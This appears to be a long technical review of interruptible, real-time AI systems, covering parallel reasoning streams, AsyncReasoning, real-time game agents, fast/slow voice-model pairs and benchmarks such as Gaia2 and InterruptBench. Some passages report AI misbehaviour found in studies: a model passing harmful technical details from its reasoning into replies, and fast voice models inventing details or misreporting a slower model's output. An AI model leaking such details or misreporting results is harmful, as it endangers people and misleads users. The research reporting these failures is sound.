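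The training data may explain part of the rise too. Claude wrote the example conversations with a column for skepticism and others for thoughts about the user, and the new models may have learned to imitate these. If so, the columns would still be useful to read, but they might not reveal thoughts that the ordinary model had but didn't write out. The judge also received eight labeled blocks of reasoning from the stream model and one from the ordinary model, which could have affected its verdicts.

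All of these conversations were short. The stream models could write at most 512 rows, or about ten seconds of output at 50 rows a second. At that speed, ten full columns would add 30,000 tokens to the context every minute. Empty cells take up no space in the cache, so a model that left most cells empty would use far less. But a model writing in eight thinking streams at once would fill its context much faster than one writing a single trace.

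### Overlapping without retraining

Yakushev and colleagues had already shown in December 2025 that an ordinary reasoning model can think and answer at the same time without retraining. Their system, AsyncReasoning, caches the keys and values of three blocks of text: the prompt, the thoughts and the reply. With each pass, the model can add to both the thoughts and the reply, using what it has written so far in each to continue the other.

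The difficulty is that the model learned from text in which a reply follows a finished trace. AsyncReasoning therefore arranges the same stored tokens in two orders:

- for the next token of the reply: prompt, thoughts so far, reply so far
- for the next token of the thoughts: prompt, reply so far, thoughts so far

The part that writes the reply receives the thoughts as if they were a complete trace, and the part that thinks receives the reply as if it were an earlier message.

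Changing the order would normally require new keys, because each stored key is rotated to fit its position. But position affects a match only through the distance between two tokens, so the software can keep the stored keys and rotate the query instead. Suppose there are 40 tokens of thoughts and 10 of reply. The newest reply token should be 9 positions after the first reply token and 49 after the first thought token. The newest thought token should be 39 positions after the first thought token and 49 after the first reply token. For each block, the software rotates the query by the angle that produces these distances. Yakushev and colleagues call this method concurrent attention. It stores every token once, and the new thought and reply tokens go through the network in the same pass.

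The reply must not get ahead of the thoughts. After every 20 tokens of thinking, or at the end of a paragraph, the software inserts a question asking whether the thoughts so far are enough to write the next paragraph or formula. It compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and pauses the reply if "no" is more likely. It then hides the question from the model.

### Checking the reported speed-ups

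Yakushev and colleagues report that their method cuts the wait for the first word of the answer by a factor of up to 80 and the total delay by a factor of up to 12. To measure delay, they have a speech program read the answer aloud and add up the time it is silent because it has no text to read. Both figures match the results for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The first word came after 4.23 seconds instead of 346.50, and total silence fell from 346.99 seconds to 28.66.

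Other tests show smaller reductions in silence. In the table, "thinks first" means that the model finishes its reasoning before it answers.

| Model and test | Accuracy, thinks first | Accuracy, AsyncReasoning | Accuracy, little or no thinking | Silence, thinks first | Silence, AsyncReasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 79% | 76% | 72% | 347 s | 29 s | 12.1 times |
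| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 94% | 94% | 84% | 650 s | 102 s | 6.4 times |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 53% | 49% | 20% | 1,914 s | 486 s | 3.9 times |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 77% | 66% | 51% | 327 s | 167 s | 2.0 times |

For Qwen3-32B, the method keeps most or all of the benefit of reasoning on the two mathematics tests and a little over half of it on MMLU-Pro. The delays are longer than commercial users would expect because the model ran on a single older GPU at about six tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, the average MATH-500 trace would take 75 seconds instead of nearly 11 minutes.

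Some delays fell by far more than the advertised 12 times. On AIME problems, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used at a time, went from half an hour of silence to a few seconds, while its accuracy fell only from 67% to 62%. But its answers averaged 13,587 tokens, compared with 573 when it thought first, so it was evidently working through the problem in the answer itself. An answer that long takes more than an hour to speak at normal speed, and none of that time counts as delay. The measure works well only when answers stay about the same length, as they roughly did for the four cases in the table.

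Small models often misjudge when to start answering. Qwen3-0.6B gave a wrong answer before its thoughts were ready on 31% of MATH-500 problems, while Qwen3-32B never did. With AsyncReasoning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 69% on that test, below the 75% it scored without thinking.

Letting the reply draw on unfinished thoughts can also expose information that should stay private. Yakushev and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 200 harmful requests. It complied with 12.5% of them when it thought first and 10.0% with AsyncReasoning. In 13 of the 20 AsyncReasoning cases, the model recalled technical details in its thoughts to judge the request, then passed them on to the user in its reply. Asking the model to check for safety before answering reduced the rate to 0.5%. This problem could affect any design in which streams have access to each other, including that of Su and colleagues.

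Yakushev and colleagues also used AsyncReasoning for the problems that arrived in two parts. They got the best results by inserting the second part into the prompt, the thoughts and the reply. Accuracy dropped sharply when the software left it out of the prompt. Repeating the new input in the thoughts and the reply worked better than a short note there that it had arrived. A model not trained on streams seems to give new information more weight when it appears where a question would normally be. A model trained on streams already has a column for the user, so it shouldn't need the copies, but nobody has run the two methods on the same test.

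### Whether reading and writing happen in the same pass

Su and colleagues describe their models as reading and writing simultaneously. Goedecke's objection in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, that a model is always doing either prefill or decode, was about micro-turns, and it is accurate for them.

One forward pass handles each row, doing prefill for the user's column and decode for the others. It processes the user's newest token together with the model's newest tokens, then predicts the next token in every output column. Moshi does the same with sound.

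The network itself doesn't separate prefill from decode. Even an ordinary decode pass takes in a token, the one the model has just produced. Red Hat's *vLLM V1* (2025) describes a redesign of the popular serving program that drops the distinction between the two phases and treats tokens from the user and the model alike. At each step, its scheduler lists how many tokens to process for each request. According to vLLM, one batch can mix prefill and decode, so the same pass may read one customer's prompt while it continues another customer's reply. This uses the hardware better but doesn't help either customer interrupt the model, whereas a row puts both kinds of work into the same conversation.

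Goedecke's objection still holds in two respects. New input has to wait for the next pass, though no user would notice a 20-millisecond delay. More seriously, an input column takes in only one token per row. That is fast enough for a person typing or speaking a few words a second, but at 50 rows a second, a 10,000-token report would take 200 seconds to read. A server that can prefill 10,000 tokens a second would process it in one second.

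Su and colleagues note that prefill still exists in their format. Software could fill thousands of rows of an input column at once, but the output columns in those rows would have to stay empty, because the model needs each row before it can write the next. An agent would therefore still have to stop writing briefly to read a long file quickly.

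## Acting while the world changes

If a model is slow to write an essay, the user only has to wait longer. But when an agent plays a video game or trades shares, its surroundings keep changing while the model thinks, so the action it chooses may suit a situation that no longer exists.

Suppose a model steers a character across a busy road in a game where the cars move every half second. The model receives the cars' positions, finds a gap, checks its reasoning and, after ten seconds, outputs "step forward". By then the cars have moved 20 times, so the action is based on positions that are 20 steps old, and the gap has probably gone. While the model was thinking, the game applied a default action at each step, such as standing still. If the model thinks for ten seconds about every move, it controls the character in only one step out of 20.

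More generally, if a model takes time T to act and the world changes every Δ, the action is T / Δ steps out of date. The model can shorten T by thinking less. It can also plan for where the cars will be in ten seconds, but this works only if it can predict both how they will move and how long it will think.

Most tests of agents hide this problem, because the environment pauses until the model has acted. Several recent ones keep the clock running.

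### Good answers that come too late

Gaia2 (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps for things like messages, calendars and cabs. The phone's clock advances while a model generates text, and emails and messages keep arriving in the meantime. In one task, the user wants to know which of several colleagues will order a cab. The agent has to message them all and, if nobody answers within three minutes, order the cab itself. A program compares every action that changes something on the phone with a solution written by a person, and actions with a deadline must fall inside a time window.

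The harness adds new notifications to the context just before each call to the model, so a message that arrives while the model is reasoning has to wait until that step ends.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. "Execution" tasks require a long series of actions in the right order, and "Time" tasks have deadlines. The three GPT-5 rows are for the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

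| Model | Execution | Time | Average of all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 2.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 | 25.8 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 got better at nearly everything except tasks with a deadline. At the high reasoning setting, it had the highest average score of any model tested but completed none of the Time tasks.

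Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time tasks with the clock stopped while the models generated text. GPT-5's score at high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore solve about a third of these tasks, but never in time. It failed the rest even with the clock stopped, so speed is only part of the difficulty. Some tasks also require several actions almost at once, which is hard for a harness that makes one tool call per step.

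These models all date from 2025. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models, using a shooting game with up to four characters in a three-dimensional arena. A separate model controls each character and receives a screenshot and a text description. In the cooperative level, the characters collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. The turn-based version waits for every model to answer before advancing. The real-time versions advance every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and a character stands still if its model has no action ready.

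The researchers turned off extended reasoning, so the delays come from processing the input, writing a short answer and, for commercial models, sending both over the internet. Gemini 3.1 Pro still typically took 3.2 seconds to respond, during which the slower game advances 13 steps and the faster one 81. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Player | Typical delay | Cooperative: turn-based | 250 ms | 40 ms | Alone: turn-based | 250 ms | 40 ms |
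|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, run locally | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Program with hand-written rules | 0 s | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini is far ahead when the game waits for it. At 250 milliseconds it falls behind Gemma, a much weaker player with a tenth of the delay. Both lose to a simple program that reacts immediately. Gemini's shooting accuracy fell from 82% in the turn-based game to 23% in the fastest one, presumably because its targets had moved. Where the models ran explains part of the gap between Gemini and Gemma, but the whole delay affects an agent in a real-time task, whatever the cause.

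Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini a more elaborate harness, with a memory and several steps of reasoning per decision, which raised its typical delay to 5.9 seconds. Gemini then played better when the game waited, slightly better at 250 milliseconds, and worse at 40 milliseconds. The same harness kept helping Qwen3.5-9B, a small local model, whose delay rose only from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

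### Fast moves and slow plans

Some situations need thought, so thinking less is not a general solution. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) varies task difficulty and available time separately. Its Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games: crossing a road, playing Snake with food that soon disappears, and cooking in a shared kitchen with a partner that follows a script. Time is measured in tokens so that the results don't depend on server speed. The game moves one step each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, from 4,000 to 32,000.

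A reactive agent, which used DeepSeek V3, chose a move within every step. A planning agent, which used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, reasoned without a time limit and then carried out a plan of several moves. Scores again run from 0 to 1, averaged over the three games. The reactive agent fell from 0.89 on easy versions to 0.15 on hard ones. The planning agent fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000.

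Cutting R1's reasoning short at the end of each step usually left it without a usable move, and it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent. Asking R1 to write a program to play the game worked for the road-crossing game but not for the other two.

The paper's own agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. R1 reasons continuously. Toward the end of each step, V3 receives the current state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, then picks a move without waiting for R1 to finish.

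In one game of Snake, V3 on its own went for the nearest food, trapped itself and collided three steps later. R1 on its own identified the food as a trap, but it was still reasoning about the board from two steps earlier, and the default action moved the snake in the wrong direction. In AgileThinker, V3 had access to R1's unfinished reasoning and headed for safer food.

This works because some conclusions go out of date more slowly than others. "Step forward now" may be wrong after one step, while "that corner is a dead end" may still hold after 20. AgileThinker scored 0.50 on the hard games and 0.58 at the fastest pace, though it used more computation than either agent alone. Its developers had to find by trial and error how much of each step to give V3. With 8,000 tokens per step, giving V3 about 5,000 worked best for crossing the road, and 2,000 for the other games.

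AgileThinker also beat the reactive agent when the games ran against a real clock, using DeepSeek's own service. It scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games, against 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57 for the reactive agent. However, each step lasted six minutes, so a game of 100 steps would take ten hours. Few real-time tasks leave six minutes between events. A faster model would help a lot. At the 1,500 tokens a second reported for DiffusionGemma, 8,000 tokens would take a little over five seconds.

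### Training a model against the clock

Another possibility is to teach a single model when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on Snake and on Frogger, another game about crossing a road. They also measure time in tokens, but allow only 50 to 400 per step, or one to eight seconds at 50 tokens a second.

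The first of three changes to the usual training was to keep the game running while the model reasons. If the model has no move ready when the step ends, the game continues without one, and the model learns from the consequences.

The second change was to add each new game state to the context as soon as it occurs, even while the model is reasoning. In ordinary agent training, the model receives a new observation only after it acts. Here it might start planning to step forward, receive a new state in which a car blocks the way, and change the plan before acting. Similar updates often confused the reasoning models in the interruption experiments, but here they come from the game instead of a user, and they arrive continually.

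The third change was to start slowly and speed up. The number of tokens per game step at training step n is

Δₙ = Δ_start × ρ^⌊n/40⌋, where ρ = (Δ_end / Δ_start)^(40/640)

The half-brackets mean rounding down, 640 is the number of training steps, and Δ_start is 1,600 tokens. For a final pace of 50 tokens, ρ = (1/32)^(1/16), or about 0.81, so the time per game step shrinks by about a fifth every 40 training steps.

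The table shows what each change added on the versions of Snake that the model had practised. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game pauses while the model thinks | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| … and new states arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| … and the pace increases gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

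The rise from 0.56 to 0.94 is good evidence that taking in new input mid-output can improve an agent's actions, because these two versions differ only in when new states enter the context. At the faster paces, the same change added only three to five points. Perhaps the model had too few tokens between states to make use of each new one, at least until the gradual schedule trained it at slower paces. The researchers added the changes in a fixed order, so the results don't show how well the gradual schedule would work without the mid-reasoning updates.

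The three models lost for different reasons in a version of Frogger they had not practised. The model trained in a paused game made no bad moves at any pace, but it was hit while thinking in 51% of games at 400 tokens per step and in every game at 50. A model trained to answer within the limit always moved in time, and won 97% of games at 400 tokens but only 24% at 50. All of its losses came from bad moves. The model with all three changes won 95% of games at 400 tokens and 69% at 50. At 50 tokens, it lost 19% of games by being too slow and 12% through bad moves, so it had learned to balance the two risks.

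Schneider and colleagues report that their model also did much better than AgileThinker, which averaged 18% on unfamiliar tasks. But they built that version of AgileThinker from the 4-billion-parameter model trained in paused games, not from DeepSeek V3 and R1, so the comparison shows the value of training under time pressure more than any weakness in using two models. Their method also has limits. The clock counts only the tokens the model generates, so reading a new state adds no time, whereas a real server would need a short prefill. The gradual schedule also requires a world whose speed the trainers can control, which is easy in a game or a simulator but impossible in real traffic.

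### Handing work to a slower model

Voice systems face the same tradeoff between speed and reasoning. Goedecke points out that a model that has to respond within a 200-millisecond slice can't be particularly intelligent. Most designers of voice systems therefore pair a fast model that keeps talking and listening with a slower one that reasons, searches or uses tools in the background. Thinking Machines does this with its interaction model. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* describes the background model as an agent that streams results back for the fast model to work into the conversation.

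The gains on hard questions can be large. The background model raised the interaction model's score on the spoken reasoning problems of BigBench Audio by 21 points, to 96.5%. *DuplexOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for a system built on Qwen3-Omni, which scored 22.2% on its own, 50.3% with a weaker background model and 77.2% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its turn-taking was almost equally good with the stronger and weaker background models (72.6% and 72.1%), so a developer could upgrade the background model without making the conversation less fluent.

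The designs differ in what the slow model receives and in what happens to its work when the situation changes. The table compares DuplexOmni with two systems from September 2026. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (Ji, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes Gander, built at Tencent, and *SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Tsinghua University and ByteDance.

| | DuplexOmni | Gander | SALMONN-duo |
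|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a slice | 480 ms | 1 second | 80 ms |
| What the slow model receives | The dialogue as text, information from the video, the state of the task | A transcript of the user's words and the most recent relevant video frames | A snapshot of the conversation |
| How results return | In fragments, while the slow model is still working | As progress reports and a final result | As text, up to 100 tokens per slice |
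| If the situation changes | The fast model stops or resets the background reasoning | The software adds new input to the running task, or cancels it | The fast model decides what to say when the result arrives |

In Gander, the slow model is a general agent such as Codex, with no extra training. The fast model can start a task, send more information to it, or cancel it. It can also ask a side question, which the software handles in a separate copy so the main task isn't interrupted. If the slow model needs permission, the fast model passes on the user's answer.

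The software attaches the user's transcribed words to each of these requests, so a small model's inaccurate paraphrase can't change the task. The transcript can still be wrong. DuplexOmni, which also uses its fast model to transcribe the user's speech, gets about 12% of words wrong overall and 25% in remarks of five words or fewer, which would include quick corrections such as "no, Tuesday".

Turning speech into text may still help the slow model. Flash-Lite scored 58.9% on the spoken problems when it received the sound directly and 77.2% when it received them through DuplexOmni. Huang and colleagues conclude that the fast model organises and filters the input. A simpler explanation is that Flash-Lite reasons better from text than from sound. They could test this by giving it a plain transcript.

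### Results that arrive late

A pair of models can still act on outdated information. The slow model in SALMONN-duo works from a snapshot, like the model that spent ten seconds thinking about the traffic. If a passenger asks for the quickest route to the airport and a train is cancelled while the slow model is planning, the plan will still include that train. The fast model may have received the announcement, but it then has to detect the conflict. Yu and colleagues did not train their fast model to correct the slow one because they assumed the slow model is usually more capable. That assumption is reasonable for facts and reasoning but less so for recent events, where the fast model may have newer information.

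DuplexOmni handles such changes by restarting its background reasoning. Its training data contain a marker that suspends and resets the reasoning, and a second marker is needed to start it again. This avoids an outdated answer but throws away the work so far. Gander can add the new information to the task in progress. This keeps the work, but the slow model then has to revise its plan, which models often fail to do.

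A result can also arrive after the user has changed the subject. For example, a user waiting for news of a delayed parcel may ask about the weather. SALMONN-duo's fast model should answer the weather question first, unless the user asks to hear about the parcel first and that information arrives in time. It got the order right in 81.9% of cases, and in 87.8% after reinforcement learning.

If the wait is long enough, the question may no longer be in the fast model's context. Gander's fast model keeps only the last 128 one-second slices, or about two minutes, and Codex can easily work for longer than that. The surrounding software records each task, so it can add back what the result is for, but anything else the user said at the time may be gone.

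### Whether the fast model delegates the right tasks

Goedecke thinks something like this approach has to be right, but doubts that a fast model will be smart enough to delegate the right tasks at the right time. If it delegates too little, the user is left with a small model's mistakes, and if it delegates too much, every exchange becomes slow and expensive. He also suspects that the background model was an easy way for Thinking Machines to get good benchmark scores.

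The rise to 96.5% on BigBench Audio can't settle this. Every question in that set is a reasoning problem, so a fast model that handed over every question would do very well. A better test mixes questions the fast model can answer with questions it can't.

Yu and colleagues ran such a test. They first had the language model inside their fast system answer each training question several times. For questions the model usually got wrong, they trained the system to begin its reply with a special token that calls the slow model, GPT-4o. The results on two sets of questions follow.

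| | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | HotpotQA (combining several facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 68.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 93.2% | 63.2% |
| Both, with the fast model deciding | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| Questions handed over | 25.0% | 61.3% |

The fast model clearly detects that HotpotQA is harder, but it is less good at choosing which questions to hand over within each set. On TriviaQA, handing over a random quarter of the questions would have given the pair a score of about 75% (0.75 × 68.5 + 0.25 × 93.2), so the model's choices added about five points. On HotpotQA, handing over a random 61.3% would have given about 48%, slightly more than the pair actually scored.

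The model can partly distinguish questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. When compared on one HotpotQA question of each kind, it leans more toward handing over the one it would get wrong about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But those questions are often hard for GPT-4o too, so handing them over helps less than one might expect.

Wrong choices about when to consult the slow model also reduce success in longer tasks. On a set of simulated customer-service calls, the pair completed 57% of tasks when the fast model decided when to consult the slow model, and 65% when it did so before every reply. Reinforcement learning that rewarded success and penalised unnecessary requests raised the 57% to 64%, and the fast model went from consulting on 48% of its turns to 63%. Training therefore recovered most of the loss, largely by making the model delegate more. The scores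 appear to rest on only about 100 tasks, so differences of a few points may be chance.

Ji and colleagues tested Gander on the tool tasks from Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. The complete system passed 40% of them, while the slow model alone, given a transcript of the request, passed 52%. The slow model alone also chose tools more accurately, scoring 0.93 against 0.76. Some of the difference comes from errors in recognising and producing speech, and the rest from how the fast model handles the request and the result. The slow model still failed almost half the tasks when working from the transcript, which limits how much better delegation could have raised the score.

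### Taking back what was said

Goedecke also worries that the fast model might keep having to retract what it just said as better answers arrive from the slow one. Designers mostly try to prevent this by having the fast model say very little until the result comes. SALMONN-duo learns to say a short filler sentence whenever it calls the slow model, and DuplexOmni's training conversations include many lines such as "I'll check that." In tests of Gander, 52% of its replies began with a filler, compared with 17% of GPT-Realtime's. A filler gives the user a quick response and contains no answer to retract, but the real answer comes no sooner.

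Fillers work only if the fast model uses them when it should wait. In the customer-service calls, it often made up details or misreported the slow model's output. GPT-5.2, the judge, found hallucinations in 83% of conversations. The rate was still 78% when the fast model consulted the slow one before every reply. Training that penalised hallucinations lowered the rate to 62%, but adding the penalty for unnecessary requests to the slow model raised it to 72%. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which handled the calls alone, had a rate of 55%.

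Yu and colleagues didn't measure how often the fast model corrected these errors, and neither did the tests of DuplexOmni or Gander. So it is unclear whether users would hear constant retractions, as Goedecke fears, or would more often hear uncorrected mistakes. Researchers could find out by comparing each result with all of the fast model's speech before that result arrived, then counting the contradictions and the corrections.

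An agent that moves or spends money has a harder choice than one that only talks. A voice assistant can say "let me check" with almost no downside. In the road game, the equivalent is to stand still until the plan is ready, which is dangerous if a car is coming.

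## Interrupting agents in the middle of a task

The timing of a correction matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may do something it can't undo before the correction arrives. If an agent deletes the wrong file or pays the wrong bill, it can't fix the mistake by writing a correction below it, as a chatbot can with a wrong statement. It has to take another action, and there may be none that restores the earlier situation.

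### Where a message waits

The harness decides where in the agent's loop of model requests and tool calls to deliver a message from the user.

Suppose a coding agent starts a 15-minute run. In the first 20 seconds the model writes two tool calls, one to edit the login page and one to run the project's tests. The edit takes one second and the tests take four minutes. Ten seconds into the run, the user sends "leave the login page alone".

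| When the harness delivers the message | Time | What the agent has done by then |
|---|---|---|
| At once, into the unfinished text | 0:10 | Nothing |
| When the text ends, before any tool runs | 0:20 | Nothing |
| When the first tool call returns | 0:21 | Edited the page |
| When both tool calls have returned | 4:21 | Edited the page and run the tests |
| When the run ends | 15:00 | Everything |

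OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, can deliver the message at 0:21. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, its built-in software treats the tool calls in one model message as a committed plan until the first call starts. If the calls run one after another, the software checks for new messages before each later call and skips the remaining calls if a message is waiting. The chat format requires a result for every call, so the software marks each skipped call as not run in its result. If the calls run in parallel, it skips none. Either way, a correction sent while the model is still writing can't prevent the first action.

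GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers who build on its Copilot agent, explains that a message sent mid-task can be delivered just before the next request to the model, after any tool call the agent has already committed to. The guide says the agent sees such a message "in real time", which is only loosely true. By default, developers' software holds messages until the current turn ends, which GitHub recommends for most messages because it is predictable and doesn't risk disrupting work in progress. The guide also warns that many corrections in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and says to consider stopping the turn and starting afresh when the change of direction is large. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a coding agent that also lets users queue messages until it has finished its current task.

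If Alice starts a run in a group chat and Bob's message joins it, OpenClaw keeps using Alice's permissions, so Bob can influence actions that he couldn't take himself. An administrator can prevent messages from joining another person's run, in which case Bob's message waits for its own run.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let users type while the agent is working. In Claude Code, pressing Enter queues the message. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that the model receives it within the same turn, as soon as the running tool calls finish. Commands for the program itself mostly wait until the turn ends. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, pressing Enter in Codex adds the message to the current turn, while pressing Tab saves it for the next one.

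| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the current turn | Enter, delivered after the running tool calls | Enter |
| Save for the next turn | Automatic for most commands | Tab |
| Deliver sooner | Ctrl+Enter | No key listed |

In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter is the faster key for sending a message, and its effect depends on what the agent is doing. If the agent is running a long command that can continue in the background, Claude Code moves the command there and the model receives the message in the same turn. If the model is only writing a response, Claude Code interrupts the turn and sends the message next, without inserting it into the unfinished response.

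Codex doesn't seem to do so either. OpenClaw can use Codex to run its agents, and its documentation describes Codex as taking in waiting messages at "model boundaries", between one request to the model and the next. *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a message that took effect only after the turn had finished, though the user expected it to enter the current response. This may be because the next boundary comes at the end of the model's answer if it has no more tools to call.

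### Continuing while a tool runs

In the login-page example, most of the four-minute delay comes from the tests, not the model. With asynchronous tool use, the agent starts a call and does other work while it waits for the result.

*Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues at Salesforce, 2024) proposes a voice agent of this kind. In the paper's example, a caller asks a travel agent for a detailed itinerary, which may take 30 seconds to prepare. While waiting, the caller asks about the weather and gets an answer. The agent then gives the itinerary when it is ready.

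Their software puts every event in a priority queue and handles the lowest numbers first. When a caller starts speaking, that event has a priority of minus infinity, so the software stops the agent's speech at once. A finished user message has −1, a clock update has 1, and developers set a number for each tool's results. Messages carry timestamps so the model can track elapsed time. The best models of 2024 could get confused when messages came out of order, even with special instructions, so the researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o for the format.

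AsyncFC, a newer system presented in *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), needs no training. It immediately answers each tool call with a placeholder, so the model can continue as if the call had returned, and can even use the placeholder as input to another call. Once the real result arrives, the software adds a message with the placeholder's actual value before the next request to the model. If the model can't continue without the result, it calls a function that waits for it.

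The software also keeps dependent calls in order. By default, it runs tools one at a time. Developers can label the data each tool reads and changes, which lets the software run calls at the same time if they don't affect each other. If a call fails, the software cancels only the calls that depend on it.

Feng and colleagues calculate the greatest possible speed-up as

R = (T_model + T_tools) / max(T_model, T_path)

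T_model is the time the model spends writing, T_tools is the total time of all tool calls, and T_path is the time of the longest chain of calls that must run one after another. Suppose the model writes for 60 seconds and makes two searches of 60 seconds each. An ordinary agent takes 180 seconds. If the searches are independent, T_path is 60 and the task could take 60 seconds, a threefold speed-up. If the second search needs the result of the first, T_path is 120 and the speed-up is at most 1.5. In practice, AsyncFC made web-search tasks 1.26 times faster and coding tasks 1.4 times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

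Claude Code has a simpler version for shell commands. A background command immediately returns an ID number and sends its output to a file, which the model can read later.

Models do much worse when they have to keep track of pending calls themselves. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on two or three tasks at once, with delayed tool results, to see whether they used the waiting time to work on another task. GPT-4.1 did best but completed all the tasks in a case correctly only 38% of the time. A typical error was continuing a task before the result it depended on had come back.

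The 38% figure overstates the difficulty. GPT-4.1 got 67% of the individual tasks right. If its mistakes were independent, it would get two tasks both right 45% of the time and three all right 30% of the time, so 38% is about what one would expect. The models are also old. Still, the contrast with AsyncFC suggests that a harness should track dependencies wherever it can.

Cao points out that when tools run in the background, the model still receives each result as a later event in a single history. Asynchronous tool use therefore shortens the wait for new information but doesn't let the model read while it writes. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) extends the method to updates from users, which can then reach the model while tools are running. But more calls may be in progress when a correction arrives, and some may be doing the wrong thing.

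### InterruptBench

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do after they receive a correction. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, a shop and the shop's management pages. Agents work by clicking, typing and opening pages.

Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message that together meant the same as the original. It did this in three ways:

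- in an addition, the first request leaves out a detail and the message supplies it
- in a revision, the first request contains a mistake and the message corrects it
- in a retraction, the first request has an extra condition and the message removes it

The researchers first let each agent complete the initial request without interruption. They then replayed the same run up to 60% of its actions, inserted the message, and let the agent continue from there. If the first run took 20 actions, for example, the message came after the twelfth. They measured success as

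SR(k) = share of the 165 tasks completed correctly within k actions of the interruption

With additions, Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within ten actions and 55% within thirty. The other models also made most of their progress in the first ten. The table shows final results for additions. The "without" column comes from runs that never received the missing detail, although the scoring still required it.

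| Model | Success without the addition | Success with it | Change in actions | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | −1.0 | +138 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | +0.8 | +671 (22%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 0.0 | +1,699 (44%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | +0.2 | +186 (20%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 27% | +0.4 | +38 (13%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | −0.5 | +89 (3%) |

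All the models clearly used the new information. The effect of the interruption on their performance is less clear, because Zou and colleagues report no runs in which a model had the complete request from the start. Some of the 45% of tasks that Opus failed may have been too hard for it even without an interruption.

The addition hardly changed the number of actions and mostly increased the number of tokens. For Haiku and Sonnet, about nine tenths of the extra tokens came from tasks that they failed both with and without the addition. On tasks where Opus succeeded both with and without the addition, it wrote about 160 more tokens with it but took two fewer actions, so it evidently continued from where it was instead of starting again.

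Opus did about as well with revisions (54%) and retractions (52%). These messages also saved about 790 tokens per task for revisions and 1,060 for retractions, probably because the uninterrupted agent kept working on a mistaken or overly narrow request. Without the message, Opus succeeded on 2% of the revision tasks but 30% of the retraction tasks. Many of the retractions apparently weren't needed for the right answer, even though the researchers had required every message to be.

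Late interruptions did not hurt agents the way late updates hurt reasoning traces. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and on 57% when it came at 80%. Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. Perhaps an agent that has already found the right page can still use it after a correction, whereas a calculation based on the wrong number is useless. The paper also reports that weaker models do worse with late messages, but its figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

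In another experiment, the first request was incomplete, partly wrong and too specific, and up to three later messages corrected it. Opus succeeded on 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message contained something the agent needed, so success was bound to rise unless the model handled the messages very badly. The increase therefore doesn't show that interrupting an agent more often helps it. DeepSeek's score fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third message, which Zou and colleagues interpret as later updates interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is only one task out of 165.

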